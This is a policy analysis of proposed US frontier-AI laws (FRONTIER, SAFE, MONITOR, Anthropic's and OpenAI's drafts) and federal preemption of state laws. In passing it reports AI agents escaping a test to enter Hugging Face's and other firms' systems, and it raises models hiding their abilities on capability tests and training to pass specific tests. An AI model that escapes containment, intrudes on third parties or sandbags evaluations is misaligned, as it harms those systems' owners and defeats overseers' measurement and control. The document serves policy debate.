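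Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued for outside evaluation, saying it would quickly build expertise the government now lacks in emergencies and show officials how companies use their own models. It would help even if the IVOs' verdicts were imprecise, because an IVO with access to internal records could notice a failure the company had missed.

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. On September 1, Trahan urged Energy and Commerce to take up the bill, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there later that month. The bill will expire in January. A new version should get a hearing more easily in a Democratic House, and Obernolte's support would help it win Republican votes in the Senate.

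## The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could decline to follow its verifier's advice. Two proposals from the first week of December 2026 would make the government's judgment binding. The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) comes from Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment, on December 2, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The next day, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act without a Republican partner.

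Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rank SAFE as the strongest federal AI legislation so far, followed by MONITOR. SAFE meets most of the demands that a coalition of advocacy groups sent to Senate leaders in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers, who included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wanted binding standards, examination of models before internal use as well as before release, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. Maloy said that the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

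### Government evaluators inside the companies

SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company deploys it, publicly or internally. MONITOR would leave the testing to licensed private IVOs, as the FRONTIER Act does.

A resident evaluator can watch a training run as it happens, ask an engineer about a strange log entry, and notice when staff stop using a safeguard because it slows them down, while an auditor who visits twice a year sees mostly what the company has prepared. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, and federal examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a law to require embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

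Testing before internal use matters because developers often use a new model for their own research first, with access to code and computers that no customer can reach. A rule that applied only at release would not cover that period, nor would it have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. Testing under SAFE could carry the same risk, because evaluators have to run a model to test it. The standards would therefore have to cover the test environment as well as the model. An evaluator on site might still have noticed the breach sooner than OpenAI did.

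Outside monitors also need legal backing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, because bank regulators are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. This criticism applies more strongly to the voluntary September accord than to MONITOR, since under MONITOR a developer with a bad report from its IVO could fail to get a license. Government evaluators still have one clear advantage over IVOs, because a company cannot replace them with more lenient ones.

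### Standards and the power to block a model

The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, would let a company release a model even if it had failed every test. The SAFE AI Act would also require companies to keep safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations.

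Much would depend on how officials wrote the standards. These could range from a loose duty to "consider" biological risk to an exact rule that expert testers must fail to get useful help with a pathogen in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts. The exact rule is easier to enforce, but it gives companies a reason to train their models to pass that particular test, so evaluators would have to keep changing the questions.

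The Secretary could also issue an emergency order against a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The ordinary blocking power would be broader, because officials could use it even when no particular attack or accident was imminent.

### Liability for what models do

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Existing law handles such cases badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, lets victims sue, but it generally covers intentional access to a computer, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. A victim could sue for negligence instead, but would have to prove that the company had been careless, probably with records that only the company holds.

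The change would affect how much companies spend on prevention. Suppose a monitoring system costs $4 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $200 million break-in from 4 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $6 million of expected damage a year, more than it costs, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would buy it. But if victims win compensation only a third of the time, the company saves just $2 million in expected payments and has no financial reason to buy the system.

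Lawmakers would still have to decide whether victims must prove that a developer was careless. Without that requirement, a developer would be liable even after taking every reasonable precaution, as companies that blast with explosives often are in American courts. A developer also cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so SAFE needs its tests and blocking power as well.

### Limits on how fast AI improves

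SAFE's most novel power concerns AI that helps build better AI. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments. A model that could do all the work of AI development might design a successor that does it faster, and that successor might do the same. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and it could cause capabilities to rise faster than people could test them.

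Under the draft, CAISI could require companies to set and follow limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop frontier models. It could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and that no earlier bill had directly addressed the pace of development. Because companies would set the limits, CAISI would need the authority to reject any that were too loose.

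Supporters call such limits "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. The legislative principles in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit internally, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

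#### Measuring capabilities

CAISI could use its scale for comparing Chinese and American models, on which a 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If the bound were 100 points every six months and a company's current model had an even chance of solving a task, its next model could have at most a 64 percent chance.

A company could evade this limit by training a model to do badly on the tests, and a model might hide its abilities without anyone telling it to. The developer cannot be sure of a model's score until training ends. By then the model may already exceed the limit, and CAISI could only prevent its use.

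The choice of starting point would affect competition. If CAISI measured growth from each company's own previous model, a company 200 points behind the leader could not catch up as long as the leader improved at the maximum rate. A single ceiling for the whole industry, rising on a schedule, would hold back the leader and let the others close the gap.

Another possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model has a perplexity of 8 if the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to each correct next token in a long text is one in eight. A better model might have a perplexity of 6. Anthropic recently shared relative figures for its models. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity promising as one of several measures.

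Developers can calculate perplexity during training, so they could stop before crossing a threshold. However, companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their raw figures hard to compare. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning after its initial training.

#### Limiting computing power

SB 27, a California bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, shows how a limit on inputs might work. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*. (They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.) The cap would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous 12 months and trained a model with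 more than 10^25 operations.

The bill would also make these developers wait a set period after changing a model's weights before using the model to automate their research. They could still test it and sell access to it while they waited. Companies would file monthly reports for independent verifiers to check, and a state office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

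A cap on the share of a company's computing power that can go to research may not slow that research for long. Suppose the cap is 40 percent and the company doubles its total computing power in a year. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as MIRI estimated in 2024, each operation achieves about 2.8 times as much by the end of the year. Together, these multiply the company's effective research capacity by about 5.7. To keep that capacity level, officials would have to lower the cap to about 7 percent by the end of the year, cutting it by more than a third every quarter.

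Inspectors could check the reports by examining a small sample of computing jobs. If a company mislabeled 5 percent of its jobs, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mislabeled job. Defining research is harder, because a company's staff could run experiments through the same product that it sells to customers, or pay a startup to do so and share the results.

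The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a simpler rule, under which a company could use a model for its own AI research only after releasing it to the public. Mowshowitz fears this would create perverse incentives. For example, a company in a hurry might release a model before making it safe.

#### Requiring human oversight

People cannot check everything that AI researchers produce. If 1,000 agents each made 20 changes to a company's code every day, 200 employees would have 20,000 changes to review. At five minutes per change, they could review only 19,200 in an eight-hour day, even if they did nothing else.

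A workable rule would probably require human approval for experiments, large training runs and changes to safeguards, and leave smaller decisions to the agents. Evaluators could test the reviewers by planting faults in some proposals and counting how many they caught. If reviewers missed most of the faults, CAISI could require more staff or fewer agents.

#### Pacing and China

Slower development in the United States could let China catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that a US slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but it would only partly offset the American slowdown. If China is six months behind and American developers halve their pace while China keeps its own, China closes the gap in a year. If Chinese progress also slows by a quarter, it takes two years. Lifland and colleagues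 want to use that time to expand domestic rules into an international agreement.

### How MONITOR's license would work

*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called in September for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3 as part of an AI safety package (Targeted News Service), would add a licensing requirement. An IVO would evaluate the developer's model, and the developer could release it only if a new regulator in the Commerce Department approved it. Senator Romney's group had proposed a license in April 2024 but dropped it by that December. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the approach the Trump administration already takes without a statute.

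A license differs from a power to block mainly in what happens when the government does nothing or cannot be sure.

| Situation | License (MONITOR) | Power to block (SAFE) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials have not decided | The model stays off the market | The developer can release a model that has met the standards and testing rules |
| The evidence is inconclusive | Officials can withhold approval | The Secretary must justify calling the model unacceptably dangerous |
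| The agency loses half its staff | Releases slow down | A dangerous model is more likely to get through |
| A developer ignores the process | The lack of a license is itself a violation | The government must show that the developer skipped a test, missed a standard or defied an order |

The second situation could be common. Suppose that one new frontier model in 100 is dangerous, and that tests flag 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the tests would flag nine dangerous ones and about 50 safe ones, so a flagged model would have only about a 15 percent chance of being dangerous.

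A licensing official could refuse a product that was probably harmless, because the applicant has to make the case for approval. An official who could only block products would have to justify stopping it, and might hesitate. A 15 percent chance of mass casualties is far too high, which is a good argument for a license. But about 50 of the 59 refusals would be mistakes, and they would hurt the companies and their customers. SAFE's binding standards and advance tests bring it close to a license in practice, but the government would still have to justify a ban.

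### The 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary would get SAFE's emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, well after California's limits, which would start on April 1, 2027. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. At the rate MIRI estimates, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by nearly 80 percent over those 18 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. If so, SAFE's limits might arrive too late to control it.

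Some delay is hard to avoid. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that the framework's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. SAFE's evaluators would need many of the same methods. The FRONTIER Act would not be much faster, since developers might have almost 21 months to hire an IVO.

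But companies don't need new scientific methods to report incidents, let evaluators on site, or disclose how much computing power goes to AI research. Congress could make these duties take effect within a few months and keep the 18 months for the standards. Evaluators who had already spent a year inside the companies would also know better what the standards should require.

### The objection from open-weight developers

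Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor or switch off the copies or block people from using them, so a standard requiring such controls would effectively ban open-weight models.

The AI industry had a similar dispute in July, when Nvidia organized an open letter against restrictions that the Trump administration was considering. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic declined, saying it did not want a ban. Masnick (2026) replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. This dispute came before SAFE, but open-weight developers could make the same complaint about a badly written standard.

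Liability could be an even bigger problem. A stranger might download a model, retrain it and run it as an agent that wrecks a hospital's computer network. The original developer could not have supervised the copy and might not know it existed. A university or nonprofit would struggle to insure itself against damage from thousands of such copies.

Regulators could address much of the first complaint by judging how dangerous a model is instead of prescribing particular controls. They could test an open-weight model with its refusals removed, as MIRI suggested in 2024, and allow its release if it could not do serious harm. Many smaller models would pass. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would fail, and should, because nobody could recall it once it was released.

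The liability rule needs a clearer limit. A developer could reasonably be held liable for abilities its model had at release, including any that users can unlock by removing its refusals, but it should not be liable for abilities that someone else added through months of training. Courts would still face hard cases between these two situations. The bill's focus on unintended actions might help limit liability, since an attack ordered by a user is not obviously unintended.

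American law also cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in Beijing. If SAFE drove American developers out of open-weight models, more American startups would turn to Chinese ones. This is a good reason to exempt models that add little to what anyone can already download.

### The shortage of government staff

If SAFE put ten evaluators in each of six companies, at $400,000 a year each for pay and overhead, they would cost $24 million a year, not counting the work of writing standards. That is more than twice CAISI's current budget. MONITOR would move the testing to private bodies, but they would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and the regulator would still need people who could judge their reports.

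Money is the easier part of the problem. Congress could charge AI companies fees, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and $24 million is little for companies that spend billions on AI. Congress could also let CAISI pay salaries above the normal federal scale, as the Great American AI Act would.

Keeping evaluators independent would be harder, because someone who works inside a company every day may come to share its views or hope for a job there. The nuclear commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, normally to seven years. AI evaluators would need to rotate much more often. Barring them from joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would also help, although it would make evaluators harder to hire.

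### Prospects

In early December, SAFE was the only one of the three main frontier bills with a Republican sponsor, because Jay Obernolte had not joined the new version of the FRONTIER Act. SAFE would need far more Republican support to pass. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were consulting experts and the relevant committees on the text, and the sponsors can introduce the bill in the new Congress in January. MONITOR will expire about a month after its introduction, so Schiff will have to reintroduce it.

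## The Senate leaders' talks and the companies' own drafts

Three senators negotiating a different bill had much more control over what Congress would vote on in 2026 than the sponsors of the SAFE and MONITOR acts, who had little. John Thune, as majority leader, set the Senate's schedule, Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota could bring Democratic votes. Public reports show no sign that they had introduced their bill by early December. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the bill would regulate, gave Congress their own plans.

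### The September talks

News of the talks broke on September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said no other bill had a chance before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft that the public had not seen. The draft built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

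The three senators described the bill differently. Cruz spoke of catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, a description that would leave out cyberattacks, which had caused much of that summer's alarm. Klobuchar said she wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing. Thune said the bill let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release.

Most of what is known about the bill's text comes from unnamed aides and a lobbyist. According to their accounts in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The bill would also override some state laws. Four days later,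 Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

A duty of care requires a company to take the precautions a reasonable company would. Courts can apply this to carmakers because many past cases show which precautions are normal, but frontier models have almost no history of this kind. A developer that tested for biological risk after every tenth update could argue that this was reasonable, and nobody would know whether it was until a judge ruled, perhaps after an attack. Letting the commerce secretary ask companies for proof of reasonable care would raise the question earlier, but they still wouldn't know what proof was enough unless someone wrote rules.

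Thune told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that Democrats had two main objections to the bill. They wanted mandatory testing, and Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the Commerce Department to have the authority to write rules. Thune feared that authority would give the executive branch too much power. Commerce's sudden directive against Anthropic in June gave him some reason to worry, but officials issued it under a broad older law. They would have less discretion under rules that Commerce had to publish and defend in advance.

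President Trump publicly opposed any such law. He posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already has "tremendous" power over the companies. After speaking with him privately, Thune concluded that Trump was "not really dug in" but preferred companies to secure their own systems. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 is consistent with that preference.

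On the same day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Newsquawk (2026), relaying a Punchbowl News report based on unnamed sources, said the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Both accounts could be true, but Newsquawk's is third-hand.

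In January, Thune will lose control of the Senate schedule and Cruz will lose the committee chairmanship, which Cantwell is in line to take. A new version will therefore probably include compulsory testing and rulemaking, both of which Thune resisted, but it will still need some Republican votes.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic said the draft turned a framework it had published in June into legislative language. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework called for mandatory independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and for government authority to block or delay dangerous releases.

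Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft, it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog summary of Politico's story. Developers would also have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

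Anthropic's proposed bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

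According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, separate from anything the evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public.

### How the burden of proof decides which models officials could stop

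The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model immediately and argue the case afterward, while Anthropic's draft would keep the model in use until Commerce persuaded a judge to suspend it. The difference matters most when a release is near and least when the evidence is strong.

| Situation | Commerce's evidence | Likely result under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A model is coaching a known user to grow a pathogen | Chat logs and a suspect | A judge could act quickly |
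| In tests, a model helps beginners grow a pathogen, but officials know of nobody who has tried it | Test results | The harm is foreseeable, but Commerce would struggle to show that it is imminent |
| The developer will publish that model's weights tomorrow | Test results and a release date | Commerce would need an order overnight, and a later one could not recall the copies |
| AI agents escape from a test and enter other companies' systems | Logs showing small losses | No order, unless Commerce can show that the next escape could reach the threshold |

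The last case resembles the Hugging Face attack. According to Politico, none of the incidents AI companies disclosed over the summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage.

It also matters how certain the judge would have to be. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C* the loss from suspending a safe model, and *H* the harm that a dangerous one would do. The average loss is *p* × *H* from waiting and (1 − *p*) × *C* from suspending the model, so suspension is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*).

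A single standard of proof cannot suit both a $1 billion loss and a million deaths. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year, so that a 30-day suspension costs about $820 million. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the lowest amount the draft covers, a suspension makes sense when *p* is above 45 percent, which is close to the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If the model could help kill a million people, and each death counts as a loss of $13 million, a suspension makes sense when *p* is above about one in 16,000.

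Much would therefore depend on whether Commerce had to prove that a catastrophe would probably happen or only that a serious risk existed. The higher standard would leave almost every dangerous model on the market, while under the lower one a judge could suspend a model that had a 15 percent chance of being dangerous. The word "risk" favors the lower standard, but "imminent" and the instruction to consider harm to the developer could push a cautious judge toward the higher one.

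Commerce would also have to learn of the danger in time. Suppose each of three steps has an 80 percent chance of success: an evaluator notices the danger, Commerce prepares its case before the harm occurs, and the judge agrees. The system would then stop 51 percent of dangerous models, or 32 percent if a lenient evaluator noticed only half of them.

Court approval has an advantage because a judge does not work for the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who issued an order would also hold the first hearing on it. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary suspend a model for two weeks and requiring a judge's approval for a longer suspension. Officials could then stop a model in time, but could not keep a safe one off the market for long on weak evidence.

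### The backlash and Anthropic's answer

AI safety advocates criticized the draft within days. It would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", Hashim reports. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers might face similar pressure, but they would need a government license. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

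Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directed judges to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Calvin is right that this instruction favors the developer, since a judge must count *C* in the formula above but has discretion over *H*. The judge would still have to consider the danger, because suspending a model would require finding a risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

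*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a public reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the company had shared the text with a few offices that wanted to see its ideas in bill form, and that the text left out some things Anthropic would like in law. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. On blocking, he wanted courts to act quickly but also to guard against abuse, as they do with urgent workplace dangers.

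Mowshowitz objects that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Workplace law is also faster than Cimino's critics might expect because, as Mowshowitz notes, a judge can order an employer to stop without notifying them first. If Anthropic's draft clearly gave judges the same power, that would address much of the complaint about delay, but not the one about proof.

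Cimino also wrote that the draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". But Politico reported that the text forbids any other "department, agency, or officer" to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The two are hard to reconcile, and a company that wanted to resist an export directive would probably cite that prohibition.

Anthropic promised to revise the clause on state laws, Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 20 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino offered only to discuss blocking further, and no revised text appears to have been public by early December. Around the start of that month, chief executive Dario Amodei asked Congress for stronger rules, but the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress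 to Regulate AI*. On December 7, Amodei acknowledged mistakes, said the team had gone beyond its task, and admitted he had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

### OpenAI's blueprint and its appeal to Congress

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. It proposed turning recent state laws on frontier models into a national law that would replace them, strengthening CAISI, and preparing the whole government for AI-related threats to computer networks and public health. Developers would have to let CAISI evaluate a model before its release, hire an outside auditor every year, and publish safety frameworks.

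*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that CAISI could not block a release under this plan. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Suppose six developers each release a model every two months and an evaluation takes one team 30 days. Three teams could just about keep up with the 36 models a year. Two teams could finish only 24, so a third of the models would be released without a completed evaluation.

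Khan also criticizes the blueprint's definitions. The blueprint attaches duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. It would also make developers report a "critical safety incident", although a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. CAISI would develop its evaluation methods together with the companies it evaluates. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private auditors.

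The blueprint is stronger on liability because it rejects blanket legal protection for companies whose models cause severe harm. But it states this as a single principle, so Congress would have to decide who could sue and what they would have to prove.

On September 9, OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would lobby for mandatory national safety requirements and support global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", LaCasse reports. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices asking them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Lehane wanted "meaningful action over policy perfection", which is sensible if Congress can strengthen a modest law later, but passing one could relieve the pressure to do more, especially if it overrode stronger state laws. Hashim makes this criticism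 of Anthropic's draft, and it applies to OpenAI's appeal too.

### Expert advice or the weakest acceptable rule

Companies have a good case for helping to write these laws. They know which tests work, how long they take and how intruders get into their systems, and few congressional staff know any of this. Some offices asked Anthropic for its text. Hashim opposes the draft but thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in how it handles company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Khan considers disclosure the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to put into practice, partly because companies have already published safety frameworks that Congress could use as templates.

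A company that drafts its own rules can be precise where that protects it and vague elsewhere. Khan finds that OpenAI's blueprint gives far more detail on replacing state laws than on the tests that would take their place. Anthropic's draft spells out what the Commerce Department must prove but sets no standards for evaluators. According to Quartz, Anthropic's June framework would have let the government block a model. The October text would leave that decision to a judge and make a block hard to obtain.

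Anthropic's draft could be self-interested without being in bad faith. Anthropic had recently lost two models to an unexplained government order, and Hashim attributes the draft to a company "focused on protecting itself" from a capricious executive branch. Fear of arbitrary officials is a good reason to involve judges, but it does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, since licensing evaluators would not let officials suspend anything. The self-certification clause is the best evidence that the draft favored what was convenient for developers.

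Congress can use the companies' knowledge without adopting their judgment of how much risk the public should accept. Developers are well placed to advise on test methods, security and realistic deadlines. But they have a direct financial interest in who chooses the evaluators, what the government must prove, and what happens if officials run out of time, so legislators should decide those points themselves. Companies should also submit their drafts publicly. Anthropic did not promise to revise its clause on state laws until outsiders had read it.

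## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

The clause that Anthropic promised to rewrite was about preempting state laws. This issue has divided supporters of AI legislation more often than any other. President Trump and many technology companies want a single national standard. Safety groups, unions and many state officials of both parties want states to stay free to act, at least until Congress passes something better.

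### The ten-year freeze and its defeat

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The freeze would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI models and automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while putting almost nothing in their place.

Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster but only allows provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. The Senate version therefore tied the freeze to federal broadband funding. The June 5 text linked it to $500 million in new grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell argued that later wording made the broadband program's full $42 billion conditional on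 the freeze.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the freeze was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it. But 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release about Cantwell's campaign against the freeze. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed it.

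Marsha Blackburn worried about how the freeze would affect state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Ted Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some of those laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting, according to Inside Privacy. Cantwell had likened the compromise to the law that shields websites from many lawsuits, calling it "Section 230 on steroids", IAPP reported. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the freeze (Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025)).

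The vote margin exaggerates the opposition to the freeze, because supporters gained little by defending it once the deal had failed. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically override state law without a federal replacement, and under this proposal Republicans would have overridden their own governors without getting any federal rules in return.

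### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried that fall to put preemption in the defense bill and failed again. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards, and told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

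An executive order cannot override a state law. Only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation authorized by statute can. Congress had passed no statute on frontier models for the state laws to conflict with, so the Justice Department's most obvious argument was that they burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farmers were in other states. The FCC's powers over communications do not clearly extend to how a company trains a model. States could also argue that Congress never attached a condition about state AI laws to the broadband grants it created.

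The order did not stop large states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law, which the order had criticized, with a lighter one, but the state's politicians had been trying to soften that law before the order.

### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the model for the other two. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers, generally those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum sets out the main differences, which follow.

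| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filings on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million after the first | $3 million after the first |

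These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, so a company can comply without doing much. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which meets California's requirement with a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. The Illinois audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has agreed on such standards for frontier models. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, as he predicted they would under Anthropic's draft.

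### How far each federal proposal would go

The proposals of 2026 differ in which state laws they would displace.

| Proposal | What states could not do | Effect on the three laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, for three years | Displaces them, along with some laws on other subjects |
| H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act (July) | Impose new duties on developers for disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk | Displaces their main requirements |
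| Anthropic's draft (October) | Regulate the same three areas, or suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Displaces their main requirements |
| SAFE AI Act (December) | Little, since states could add their own safeguards | Apparently leaves them in force |

#### The three-year freeze

The Great American AI Act would not override state laws about what happens after a model's release, or laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud laws. But it defines development to include setting a model's training goals, training or fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe to release. Trahan's office said the clause would displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers summarize their training data, and part of a law on labeling AI content. The office said the frontier laws would be "federalized", although the draft draws no such distinction, Roll Call reported.

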